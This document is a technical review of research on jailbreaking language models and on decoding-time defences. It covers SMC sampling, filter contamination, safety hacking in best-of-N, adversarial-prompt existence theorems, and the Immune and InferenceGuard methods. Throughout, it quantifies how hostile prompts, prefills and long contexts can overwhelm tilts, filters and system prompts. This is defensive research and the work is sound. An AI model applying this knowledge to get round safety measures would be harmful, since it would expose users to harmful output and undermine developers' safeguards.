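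Here it helps to draw tokens from the token-by-token tilt instead of the base model, as Zhao and colleagues do with their estimated values. With exact values, the probability of refusing at the first of the ten points rises from 0.1% to about 9%, and a single answer is enough to match the exact tilt. In the toxic-story test, drawing tokens from the tilt gave near-exact sampling with orders of magnitude fewer parallel answers than SMC that drew them from the base model. Resampling then made little difference, because the values had already influenced which tokens were drawn.

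### How the cost depends on the shift

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound on how far SMC's output can be from the exact tilt. The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of answers, so it also limits the error in the harm rate:

distance ≤ √( H² · C · (E + 1) / N )

H is the number of steps, and N is the number of partial answers. C is the largest factor by which the exact tilt raises the probability of any next step, and E measures the error in the estimates of V. A hostile context has its effect through C. At the last of the ten points in the example, refusing has a value of 1000 and the prefix has a value of about 2, so the tilt raises the probability of refusal by a factor of about 500.

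With ten steps, exact values and C = 500, the bound guarantees a distance below 0.1 only when N is at least five million. This is far too loose for the example, where a thousand independent samples get within about a percentage point of the correct harm rate. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities determine how much sampling is needed.

Golowich and colleagues checked this with a task in which the base and target distributions came from the same model given different prompts. When they supplied exact values of V and varied the prompts, SMC's error rose and fell with the gap between base and target at each step. When they removed the gap and varied the accuracy of V, the error changed with that accuracy. They built the task to test their theorem rather than to study attacks, but a defender who wants a jailbroken model to answer as it would have answered the plain request has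 a similar problem.

However, a small sampling error does not guarantee good answers. With 32 samples each, SMC beat best-of-N on most problems in a mathematics benchmark, but its answers were often more accurate when the estimates of V were less accurate. Golowich and colleagues do not explain why.

People use few partial answers in practice. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) found that approximation quality levelled off at around 10 to 25 partial answers in the scenarios it tested, and used 10 throughout. Ten seems reasonable when the base models already produce suitable answers fairly often, but at p = 0.99, ten independent samples contain no safe answer 90% of the time.

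### What learned values can repair

Accurate estimates of V can largely make up for a shortage of safe candidates, because they let the sampler put more weight on a refusal before it has sampled one. But they cannot do better than the exact tilt they help to approximate.

Small errors also accumulate over a long answer. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) show that without value estimates for partial answers, the computation needed for sampling can grow exponentially with the number of steps T. SMC reduces this to a polynomial in T if the Bellman error is at most about 1/T. The Bellman error is the mismatch between the estimated value of a prefix and the average estimated value one step later. Compounding roughly explains the threshold. Over 100 steps, an error of 1% per step multiplies to a factor of 2.7, while an error of 10% multiplies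 to almost 14,000.

Zhu and Lu also prove that a sampler cannot reach arbitrary accuracy by following imperfect value estimates along a single answer. It must either track many partial answers or add a correction step. Their bound for SMC grows with the sixth power of L, the largest factor by which the estimated value may change in one step. L is large when a model that was about to comply refuses instead.

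Estimates of V may be worst in the contexts where a defender needs them most. If a prefix has harmful continuations 99% of the time and a true value of about 11, a sample of 100 continuations will contain no refusals 37% of the time, giving an estimate of 1. One refusal gives an estimate of 11, and two give 21. A learned function can average over many similar prefixes, but this only helps if its training data include prefixes like the attacker's.

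Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied how rare targets affect learning by varying the strength of the tilt on the same toxic-story model. Rejection sampling kept 0.99% of the stories at the weaker setting and 0.06% at the stronger one, where learning V became difficult. Part of the difficulty may come from their small network, which they chose because the sampler has to evaluate it repeatedly.

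To make the target less rare, they retrained the base model on the sampler's output and then learned V again. The KL divergence between the target and the distribution from which they drew tokens fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and to 7.02 after two, and the stories came closer to the target's toxicity. A safety version would have to move the model towards safe answers in hostile contexts, which would be safety training rather than a decoding-time defence.

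The value function V may learn some of what it needs from ordinary prompts. Once the model has refused, the rest of its answer is usually safe, and V could learn this without seeing any attacks. But V would rate an apology too highly if the hostile context led the model to apologise and then comply.

### When the filter makes mistakes

If a system recognises that all its samples are harmful, it can send a fixed refusal instead. With a perfect filter, this reduces the harm rate to zero for any number of samples N, and a shortage of safe samples only increases computation and makes the system less helpful. Real filters let some harmful answers through.

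Take a filter that passes 2% of harmful answers and 98% of safe ones in every context. The table follows from Bayes' rule.

| Harm in the base distribution | Share of answers that pass | Harm among passed answers | Average draws per passed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 0.02% | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 16% | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 3.0% | 67% | 34 |
| 0.999 | 2.1% | 95% | 48 |

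The filter's error rate is 2% in every row. It divides the odds of harm by 49, so it acts like a tilt of 3.9 nats, and an attacker can overcome it by shifting the base distribution far enough. At p = 0.99, the 2% of harmful answers that pass the filter outnumber all the safe answers. To bring harm among the passed answers down to 1%, the filter would have to pass only about one harmful answer in 10,000, even on text that an attacker has influenced. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that published judges did badly on attacked answers, so that accuracy is hard to assume.

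Drawing more samples raises the harm rate of a system that refuses when no sample passes the filter. With one draw at p = 0.99, the system sends a harmful answer 2% of the time and a fixed refusal 97% of the time. With 64 draws, it finds an answer that passes 85% of the time, but two-thirds of those answers are harmful ones that the filter passed by mistake, so it sends a harmful answer 57% of the time.

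Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, give a general bound on this contamination. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the filter's score over the base distribution, b the score an answer needs to pass, and q the share of answers that pass. Then

harm among passed answers ≤ ε² / (b²·q)

For the filter in the table, scores are 0 or 1 and b = 1, so ε² is the 2% error rate. At p = 0.01 the bound is 2.1%, far above the true 0.02%. At p = 0.99 it is 68%, almost exactly the true figure. ε and b are the same in both cases, and the bound rises only because q shrinks. A developer who knew only the filter's average error could not foresee this change.

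### How ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes

So far the system has treated all answers that pass the filter alike. Wachi and colleagues study a system that uses a second model to rank these answers for quality and returns the highest-ranked one. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

Their theorem for finite N compares how often safe and unsafe answers get high rankings. Choose any score t. Let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe draw. If at least one unsafe answer scores above t and no safe one does, the system must return an unsafe answer. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

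(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N

A similar argument gives an upper bound, because the system must return a safe answer when at least one safe answer scores above t and no unsafe answer does.

Now suppose that 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. With t set at the highest safe score, a is zero and u is 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. The arithmetic is the same as in this section's first calculation, where 500 samples under a hostile prompt almost always included at least one of the 1% of answers that were safe. Here, they almost always include at least one of these unsafe answers, even if no attacker has shifted the base distribution.

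Wachi and colleagues also prove that this can happen even when the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small, as long as N is large enough and the unsafe answers have the advantage among the very highest scores. In a simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. When the ranking scores were much noisier for unsafe answers than for safe ones, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the noise was equal, the rate fell to zero by N = 32.

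The effect was much smaller with real models. The researchers drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to each of 714 test prompts from three safety benchmarks. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate HarmBench classifier to decide which were actually unsafe. The rates below leave out cases in which no response passed the filter.

| Filter | Ranking model | Safety hacking at N = 1 | Safety hacking at N = 256 |
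|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Since the first two rows use the same responses and the same filter decisions, the difference at N = 256 comes entirely from the ranking. With either ranking model, only unsafe responses passed the filter in 1.6% of cases. An unsafe response outranked at least one safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. More samples therefore made the system safer or less safe depending on which answers the ranking model scored highest.

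The last row understates the increase in the harm rate because it leaves out abstentions. With ShieldGemma, the system abstained 14% of the time at N = 1 and 1% at N = 256. If abstentions count as safe, the harm rate rose from roughly 10% to roughly 15%. All these figures depend on the HarmBench classifier, which the researchers do not treat as ground truth.

They propose limiting the amplification with constrained pessimistic sampling, which chooses at random among the answers that passed the filter and caps how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. In the simulation it kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With Skywork it did worse than taking the top answer, at 8.7% against 6.8%, because Skywork's highest scores tended to go to safe responses. An exact reward tilt applied to the passed answers has a similar cap. It can raise the odds of harm by at most a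 factor of exp(λR), whereas best-of-N has no such limit as N grows. Neither constrained pessimistic sampling nor the exact tilt removes the harmful answers that the filter let through.

The theory assumes independent samples that the system filters once, so it does not cover SMC. Wachi and colleagues suspect that repeatedly steering an answer towards high scores could amplify filter errors even more, but they have not tested this. SMC could plausibly amplify them this way. If the value function overrates a harmful partial answer early on, copies of that answer could fill most of the set before any of them is complete.

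## Theorems on the existence of adversarial prompts

The calculations so far assumed the attacker's shift, for example a base harm rate of 0.99 or 0.9999. Two papers try to prove that prompts causing large shifts exist even for models that almost never misbehave when asked plainly. Both proofs depend on assumptions about how context changes a model's distribution, and whether a fixed reward tilt could ever be enough depends on the same assumptions.

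### A model as a mixture of two components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the base distribution as a mixture:

π0 = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

The mixture has an ill-behaved component P₋, with weight w before any prompt, and a well-behaved component P₊. Sampling from it is like picking one of two authors at random and then printing a whole text by that author. For the Llama models they studied, Wolf and colleagues put log(1/w) between 18 and 30, so w is between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion.

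They score each sentence's behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and judge the model in a given context by the average score of its next sentence. One assumption is that the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ after *every* prompt. The other is that, however much text P₋ has already produced, its next sentence carries on average more than d nats of evidence that P₋ and not P₊ wrote it. The distinguishability d is therefore a lower bound on the average KL divergence between the two components' next sentences. Their estimates of d range from 5 to 20.

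### Context as evidence

When the model receives a context s, Bayes' rule updates the weights of the two components:

odds of P₋ after s = w/(1 − w) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A context that is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ raises the odds of P₋. If each sentence adds d nats to the log-odds, then after k sentences they are about d·k − log(1/w). With w = e^−20 and d = 5, the log-odds start at −20 and reach zero after four sentences. P₋ has 0.7% of the weight after three sentences and 99.3% after five, so a developer who tested contexts of up to three sentences would see little wrong.

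The main theorem says that for any ε > 0, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that a sufficient length in sentences is

(1/d) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The sentences counted by the first term make the two components equally likely. Those counted by the other two terms shrink the remaining weight of P₊ until it can hardly affect the average score. For w = e^−20, ε = 0.1 and d = 5, the total length is about 4.7 sentences. Lowering w to e^−30, which makes the bad component 22,000 times rarer, adds only two more. These lengths are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may exist.

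### System prompts, conversations and best-of-N

Developers often put a protective system prompt in front of whatever the user writes. Wolf and colleagues model it as text from P₊, which counts as evidence against P₋. Under some further assumptions, a protective prompt of m sentences lengthens the guaranteed adversarial prompt by

(d′/d)·m + (σ/d)·√(m/δ) + 1

sentences. Here d′ is an upper bound on the average evidence per sentence, σ measures how much the evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. On one model they estimated d = 20, d′ = 30 and σ² = 50. With those values and δ = 0.1, ten protective sentences cost the attacker 19.5 more. That's a decent exchange rate for the defender, but the system prompt has a fixed length and the attacker's text doesn't.

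The model's own replies also count as evidence. A refusal in the first turn becomes part of the context for the second turn and favours P₊, so the theorem for conversations requires more hostile text in total than the theorem for single prompts.

A prefill reverses this, because the attacker writes the start of the reply. Wolf and colleagues don't discuss prefills, but Bayes' rule applies to all earlier text regardless of who wrote it. Suppose P₋ opens compliantly in 90% of answers and P₊ in one of every ten thousand. A compliant opening then adds log 9,000, or 9.1 nats, nearly as much as two sentences at d = 5. This would explain why a few words in the answer can have as much effect as a much longer prompt.

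By the theorem, best-of-N with a perfect reward lengthens the attacker's prompt by (log N)/d sentences. With N = 1000 and d = 5, that is 1.4 sentences. For each further hostile sentence, the defender needs about 150 (e^5) times as many samples.

### What a fixed tilt adds

The following argument is an analogy to the results of Wolf and colleagues, who do not analyse reward tilts. A tilt lowers the log-odds of harm by at most λR in any context, while each hostile sentence raises them by about d. The attacker therefore needs at most λR/d more sentences to offset the tilt, however long the prompt already is.

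In the table, we assume that w = e^−20 and d = 5, that every answer from P₋ is harmful, and that no answer from P₊ is. The tilt favours safe answers by a factor of 1000.

| Hostile sentences | Harm with no defence | Harm with the tilt | Harm with best-of-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.0007% | about 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 99.995% | 96% | 96% |
| 7 | over 99.999% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

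Best-of-1000 does better than the tilt at five sentences, but both fail at six. A stronger tilt would still fail, but only after more sentences. Doubling λ forces the attacker to add another 1.4 sentences and, as calculated in the section on λ, increases needless refusals.

The analogy fails if P₋ sometimes behaves well. Suppose 1% of its answers are refusals. Then the base harm rate levels off at 99% as the context grows, because more context can only make it more certain that P₋ is writing. A tilt with a factor of 1000 then holds harm to 9% for any length of prompt, and best-of-1000 would almost always include a refusal.

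The proof for best-of-N has a gap. When all N samples come from P₋, the proof treats the selected sample as an ordinary draw from P₋, even though it has the highest reward of the N. This doesn't matter if everything P₋ produces is equally bad. But the theorem assumes only that P₋ is bad on average, so selection could still find acceptable answers.

### The experiments on Llama 2

Nobody can extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They used the 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat and a copy they had tuned to show the negative side of agreeableness. In one test, the unmodified chat model served as P₊. The divergence between the two models stayed at around 20 nats per sentence or more as the context grew, which led to the estimate d = 20.

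In another test the chat model served as the whole mixture. Its divergence from the ill-behaved stand-in now fell as the hostile context grew, roughly linearly at first. The fitted line gave log(1/w)/d = 3, which predicts that the model will start behaving badly after about three sentences, and it did so at a similar length. A protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The model gave two kinds of answer, one showing the bad behaviour and one trying to avoid it. A mixture would produce this pattern, but a model whose behaviour changed gradually would not.

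Together, though, the two tests are awkward for the theory, because the same chat model had to resist the hostile context in the first and give way to it in the second. The stand-ins and contexts differed in formatting, and Wolf and colleagues chose the first format because the chat model resisted it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires only one kind of context to work. But it does suggest that the form of a context can determine whether its evidence has any effect, which a single number d doesn't capture.

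The estimate of 20 nats may also be too high as a measure of bad behaviour, because a model tuned on a narrow set of statements will differ from an ordinary model in wording and layout as well as attitude, and the divergence includes all of these. The statements expressed attitudes, so values of d and w measured on them may not apply to requests for dangerous instructions.

Wolf and colleagues repeated the second test on a pretrained model without safety training and found a d about five times smaller. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, and so easier to bring out with a prompt. Suppose, with numbers invented apart from the fivefold ratio, that training lowers w from 1% to e^−20 and raises d from 1 to 5. The trained model is far safer on plain requests, yet the length of the guaranteed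 adversarial prompt falls from 8.3 sentences to 4.7. If the conjecture is right, tilts also protect less after training, because a tilt of 6.9 nats would lengthen the guaranteed prompt by 6.9 sentences before training but only 1.4 after it.

### Whether evidence keeps accumulating

Any model's distribution can be written as a mixture, for instance by grouping the sources of its training text, so the mixture alone is a weak assumption. The strong assumptions are that P₋ stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from P₊ at every length.

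As evidence for a mixture, Wolf and colleagues show that simple classifiers can separate desired from undesired statements using the internal states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with an average accuracy of 95% over 100 behaviours. This evidence is weak, because a model could represent the difference without its answers coming from two components whose weights follow Bayes' rule. Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that the last step, which turns internal states into probabilities, is not linear, so the separation doesn't carry over directly to the probabilities.

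A better test is whether the model's behaviour shifts as Bayes' rule predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, each with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and gave the model up to 128 examples in its context. They also steered the model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations while it ran. In their account, examples supply evidence for the persona and steering changes the persona's prior odds, so the two effects should add in log-odds.

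Predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 on steering strengths left out of the fit. The probability of persona-like answers stayed low, rose quickly and then levelled off, and steering moved the point at which the rise began. Steering is probably the closest measured counterpart to a reward tilt, since in this model it changes the log-odds by an amount that does not depend on the context. But a reward tilt does not change the activations, and its effect depends on how well the reward model scores the answers.

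Bigelow and colleagues model the accumulated evidence as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below one, so later examples add less than earlier ones. They also chose personas that models pick up within 128 examples, so their results don't show how often behaviours resist longer contexts. And a good fit to yes-or-no choices is not enough to show that a model writes long answers as a mixture.

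Wolf and colleagues' result still holds, in a weaker form, when each sentence provides less evidence as the context grows. In an appendix, they let the evidence per sentence shrink with the context length k, down to d/k^η for some η below 1. The total evidence is then at least d·k^(1−η), which still grows without limit. With η = 0.5 and the earlier numbers, the sufficient length rises from 4.7 sentences to about 22. The tilt with a factor of 1000 raises it to about 37, so the tilt now adds about 15 sentences instead of 1.4.

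If the evidence from each added sentence shrinks faster, the conclusion can fail. Suppose the first sentence adds 5 nats and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total never exceeds 10 nats, so the log-odds of P₋ never rise above −10 and no context of this kind turns the model. A fixed tilt could then be enough for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues' power law implies that the total grows without limit, but their evidence covers only their personas and up to 128 examples. Extrapolating to contexts thousands of times longer would be a guess.

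### An attacker with limited reach

Su and colleagues instead split a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker can change the query but not the concept. Each concept has n possible answers, h of them harmful, and the model's response to a prompt is a probability distribution over those n answers.

They then divide all such sets of probabilities into two zones. A set is in the harmful zone if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least t, and in the safe zone otherwise. The threshold t should be small, since an attacker who can ask repeatedly needs only 1/t attempts on average to get a harmful answer that has probability t. The attacker's reach ρ is the greatest distance that rewording the query can move the model's probabilities towards the harmful zone.

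Their theorem considers the models that safety training might produce. The probability that such a model yields to the attacker is at least

1 − g · (1 − Φ(a + ρ√(n−1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a is approximately (h − 1 − (n−1)t) / √((n−1)·t·(1−t)). The factor g measures how strongly training concentrates models in the part of the safe zone beyond the attacker's reach, compared with choosing the n probabilities uniformly at random.

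The value of a depends on the ratio of harmful to safe answers. If probability is spread at random over 1,001 answers, 301 of them harmful, the harmful total will nearly always be close to 30%, because random differences between so many answers average out. With t = 10%, almost every possible response is in the harmful zone, and less than one part in 10^60 is in the safe zone. Su and colleagues argue that training text contains so many harmful answers to a harmful request that no hand-made set of refusals can match them, which leaves the safe zone tiny.

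But safety training does not set probabilities at random. A model that refuses in the same words 99.9% of the time is in the safe zone however long the list of harmful answers is. The theorem accounts for this through g, which can be enormous. With 1,001 answers, 1,000 probabilities can vary independently. If training halved the range of each, g would be about 2^1000, or 10^301, and the lower bound would fall far below zero and rule out nothing. Su and colleagues say that the result holds only if training doesn't concentrate models in an extremely safe area. Safety training is meant to concentrate them there, so the theorem seems too weak a basis for calling jailbreaks unavoidable.

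The count of answers is also somewhat arbitrary. A refusal can take as many forms as a set of instructions, and the framework has no rule for whether two phrasings of one refusal count as one answer or two. Changing the counting rule changes h/n, and therefore the size of the safe zone, even though the model stays the same.

Limited reach would matter a great deal for a reward tilt, though this is again an analogy, since Su and colleagues don't make the comparison. If distance is measured by total variation and the model answers a plain harmful request harmfully 1% of the time, an attacker with a reach of 0.5 can raise this to at most 51%. A tilt with a factor of 1000 then brings it back down to 0.1%. For 10% of answers to be harmful after the tilt, the attacker must raise the rate before the tilt above 99.1%, which takes a reach of 0.98.

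On the log-odds scale that is a move of 9.3 nats, which takes about two sentences in Wolf and colleagues' model at d = 5. Log-odds have no maximum, so even a large shift beyond a reach of 0.98 raises the reach by less than 0.02. Whether a fixed tilt can hold therefore depends on whether real attackers hit a limit before that point, and Su and colleagues assume a value for the reach without measuring it.

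### Finding the prompt, and answers with no probability

A proof that a prompt exists doesn't give an attacker the prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that suitable prompts are common in a certain sense, but only for someone who has P₋, which they acknowledge is inaccessible in real applications. Their substitute for P₋ worked well enough on Llama 2, but they had that model's weights. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can find the queries that use the full reach. Neither theorem gives the number of attempts an attacker would need against a model behind an API, or covers a defender who screens prompts before the model receives them.

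Both results also require harmful answers to have some probability to begin with. If w is zero, log(1/w) is infinite and Wolf and colleagues' bound gives no finite prompt length. Su and colleagues assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible. The model itself nearly always gives them some probability, but a decoder that drops unlikely tokens can exclude them. Because the decoder applies its cut-off separately in each context, a harmful answer that it excludes after a plain request may pass the cut-off after a hostile prompt.

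The mixture theorem requires much more than a non-zero probability. A model that has never learned the chemistry behind some weapon still gives every string of words some tiny probability, including correct instructions. If we set w to e^−100 for this reason and d to 5, the formula would predict correct instructions after about 21 sentences, which is hard to believe unless the prompt itself supplied the chemistry. More likely, such a model has no component that writes correct instructions reliably and stays distinguishable at every length, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Removing knowledge from a model could therefore protect it in a way that making harmful answers rarer does not.

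## Guarantees claimed for decoding-time defences

In the existence theorems, a developer first trains a model, and an attacker then looks for a prompt that it handles badly. A decoding-time defence acts after the prompt arrives, which seems to reverse this order. Ghosal and colleagues base their case for Immune on this reversal. They and two other groups prove guarantees for defences that don't change the model's weights.

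### Who moves last

Ghosal and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker picks a prompt to make the answer less safe and the defender picks a policy, meaning a rule for answering, to make it safer. Any game of this kind satisfies

max over policies (min over prompts of safety) ≤ min over prompts (max over policies of safety)

On the left, the defender commits to a policy and the attacker replies with the worst prompt for it. On the right, the attacker commits first. If there are two hostile prompts and each policy can block only one of them, the defender always loses when moving first and always wins when moving second.

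Ghosal and colleagues describe the move from training to decoding as a switch from min-max to max-min. By the usual convention the inner player moves second, so their labels are reversed, and the switch as written could only lower the safety that the defender can secure. Their verbal argument doesn't depend on the labels. The attacker's prompt is fixed once it is sent, so the decoder only has to find a safe answer to that prompt.

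But a trained model also receives the prompt before it answers. If training could choose the best response to every prompt separately, the two sides of the inequality would be equal and the order wouldn't matter. Training falls short of this because it adjusts one set of weights on a limited set of prompts, and the result may not carry over to others.

A decoder has a similar weakness. Immune's response depends on the base model, the reward model and a few settings, all of which the developer chose before the prompt arrived. An attacker who knows them, or who can try many prompts, can look for one that this combination handles badly. The defender has again moved first against such an attacker, since running a fixed program is not a new choice. In Ghosal and colleagues' formula, the attacker minimises the safety of answers from the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the defence would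 minimise the safety of answers from the defended model instead. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested Immune only on fixed datasets, not against attacks designed with the defence in mind.

The remaining argument is practical. Recognising a harmful answer may be easier than training a model never to start one, so the reward model may generalise better than the refusals do. A developer can also replace a reward model without retraining the main model. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) argues that training-time alignment is expensive to repeat and may not keep pace with new jailbreaks. A developer who updates the defence after seeing a new attack does move second, but only until the attacker responds.

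### Immune's algorithm and its bound

Immune draws each token from a few likely candidates, reweighted by the estimated safety reward of their continuations, so it can't choose a safe token that isn't among those candidates. The main experiments use ten candidates and α = 1, where α corresponds to 1/λ, so the strength of the tilt depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

Immune raised the average response time only from 3.5 to 5.0 seconds on LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.6 to 27.9 seconds on MiniGPT-4-13B. Generating full continuations for ten candidates at every token would be much slower, so the implementation probably uses an estimate of the average reward that takes much less computation.

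The theorem compares two averages. One is the safety reward of ideal answers to ordinary prompts, and the other is the reward of Immune's answers to hostile prompts. If rewards run from 0 to R, the gap between them satisfies

gap ≤ R · √KL(P_ord ‖ P_adv) + α · KL(ρ* ‖ π0)

P_ord is the distribution of ordinary prompts for a given request, P_adv is the attacker's distribution, and ρ* is the distribution of ideal answers. The prompt term, which contains the square root, depends on the distance between ordinary and hostile prompts. The answer term measures how far the base model is from giving ideal answers.

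The gap cannot exceed R, so the prompt term is uninformative once its KL divergence reaches 1. Suppose ordinary users always send the plain request, and the attacker sends it with probability m and hostile prompts otherwise. The divergence is then log(1/m), and the bound is informative only if the attacker sends the plain request more than 37% of the time. A slightly tighter bound in the proof lowers this threshold to 14%. If the attacker never sends the plain request, the bound is infinite.

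Ghosal and colleagues avoid an infinite bound by restricting the attacker, who pays a penalty β for departing from ordinary prompts. The best attack under this penalty is itself a tilt:

P_adv(q) ∝ P_ord(q) · exp(−S(q)/β)

S(q) is the average safety reward of the undefended model's answers to prompt q. The assumed attacker can only reweight prompts that already occur in the ordinary distribution, but a small β still allows a large divergence from that distribution. The paper argues that β can't be too small, because the prompts would stop making sense. An attacker who only wants the answer has little reason to care whether the prompts make sense, unless something screens them.

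The prompt term also wrongly attributes the loss to the change in prompts. An ideal answerer should lose little or nothing when prompts turn hostile, because it can still answer safely by refusing. The loss actually comes from the answer term, which Ghosal and colleagues expect to be small because most models have already had safety training. But their proof evaluates this term at hostile prompts, where that training may have failed.

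To see how large the answer term gets, suppose harmful answers have reward 0 and safe ones reward 1, and let ρ* be the base distribution restricted to safe answers. The term then limits the harm rate to log(1/(1 − p))/λ, where p is the harm rate before the tilt. The table uses the tilt from the earlier examples, which favours safe answers by a factor of 1000.

| Harm before the tilt | Limit from the answer term | Harm under the exact tilt |
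|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 100% | 50% |

The bound is loose, but it stops guaranteeing anything at about the point where the attacker's shift cancels the tilt. So the theorem agrees with the log-odds calculation and is subject to the same limitation.

Three details weaken the theorem's application to Immune. The proof assumes that the decoder is optimal for whole answers, which Immune's token-by-token rule generally isn't. The rule sometimes favours safety more than the optimal decoder would, so the bound may still hold, but it would need another proof. The theorem also uses the full base distribution, while Immune samples each token from ten candidates. If every ideal answer begins with a token outside those ten, the divergence from what Immune can sample is infinite. Finally, the gap uses the reward of an answer to the *hostile*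 prompt, so if the rewording misleads the reward model, a harmful answer counts as safe.

### Immune's results

Ghosal and colleagues tested Immune on five open models that accept images and text, all from 2023 and early 2024. The table gives average attack success rates on JailbreakV-28K, a collection of text jailbreaks paired with images. They drew three responses per prompt and counted an attack as successful if the judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged any of them. The other defences either add a safety instruction to the prompt or adjust token probabilities without a reward model.

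| Model | No defence | Best rival | Immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 60.3% | 19.2% | 2.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.4% | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 67.2% | 27.7% | 18.3% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 70.6% | 33.2% | 32.9% |
| Qwen-VL | 23.0% | 14.4% | 8.6% |

The abstract's reductions of 57.82% and 16.78% are the differences in the LLaVA-1.6 row, so they are percentage points. Immune reduced successful attacks by 96% relative to the undefended model and by 87% relative to the best rival defence.

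LLaVA-1.6 is also one of the two models on which Immune did best. On MiniGPT-4-13B, Immune barely beat the best rival defence. Prompts built around a logical argument never succeeded against Immune on either LLaVA model, but on MiniGPT-4-13B they succeeded 57% to 59% of the time, depending on the accompanying image. Immune used the same settings and reward model in every case, so the difference presumably comes from the base distributions. MiniGPT-4-13B may rarely have had a refusal among its ten candidates, or the shift may have been too large for the tilt to correct.

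Immune also lowered the attack success rate when the hostile content was in the image. For images optimised without any limit on the visible change, the rate fell from 64.8% to 16.0% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 49.5% to 17.0% on Qwen-VL.

The loss of usefulness looks small. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of visual reasoning, the score fell from 34.07 to 33.75, while AdaShield, a rival defence that adds a safety instruction, lowered it to 27.25. But MM-Vet covers tasks such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic, so it is little help in judging performance on borderline requests, where a safety reward would probably cause needless refusals.

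In one experiment on Qwen-VL, Ghosal and colleagues compared training with steering at decoding time. Training with direct preference optimisation lowered the attack success rate from 23.0% to 18.1%. Using the reward implicit in the trained model to steer the original model lowered it to 15.3% or 12.1%, depending on how they estimated the average future reward. Steering with Immune's separate reward model lowered it to 8.6%. Some of Immune's advantage over training therefore seems to come from acting at decoding time and some from a better reward.

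It is unclear which judge scored this comparison. Ghosal and colleagues name GPT-4, but the figures for the undefended model and for Immune match those in the main results to two decimal places in every category, and they name Llama Guard 3 as the judge for the main results. The comparison is still valid if this is only a labelling mistake, but if it mixes scores from two judges, a gap of three points means little.

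### A safety budget that must hold with probability one

The average reward can be high even when some answers are very harmful. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) presents a method called InferenceGuard that aims for a stronger guarantee. A cost model gives each new token a safety cost of zero or more, and the total for an answer must stay within a budget d almost surely, meaning with probability one, and not just on average.

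InferenceGuard adds the remaining budget z to the information that guides the next token. It starts at d and changes with each token according to

new z = (old z − safety cost of the token) / γ

γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, the rule simply subtracts each cost. As long as z is positive, the decoder pays only the ordinary task cost, which is low for helpful answers. Once z reaches zero, the cost becomes infinite.

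The theorem states that if an optimal policy exists and its expected cost is finite, that policy stays within the budget with probability one. This is because exceeding the budget has infinite cost, so any positive probability of doing so would make the expected cost infinite.

The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on whether a policy of finite cost exists. This condition is easy to meet when the model writes the whole answer itself. A language model's next state is just the old text plus the chosen token, so one complete answer within the budget is enough, and a short refusal will usually do. The condition can also hold for hostile prompts if the cost model still gives refusals a low cost.

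Finding such an answer is a separate problem. InferenceGuard replaces the infinite cost with a large finite penalty and searches in blocks of 32 tokens. It samples 128 or 512 continuations, scores them, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. When it can't compute the costs of unfinished answers directly, a small network uses the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will stay within budget. If every continuation fails, InferenceGuard tries once more, avoiding tokens that the failed continuations had in the same positions. If the second attempt also fails, it continues with the candidates it has.

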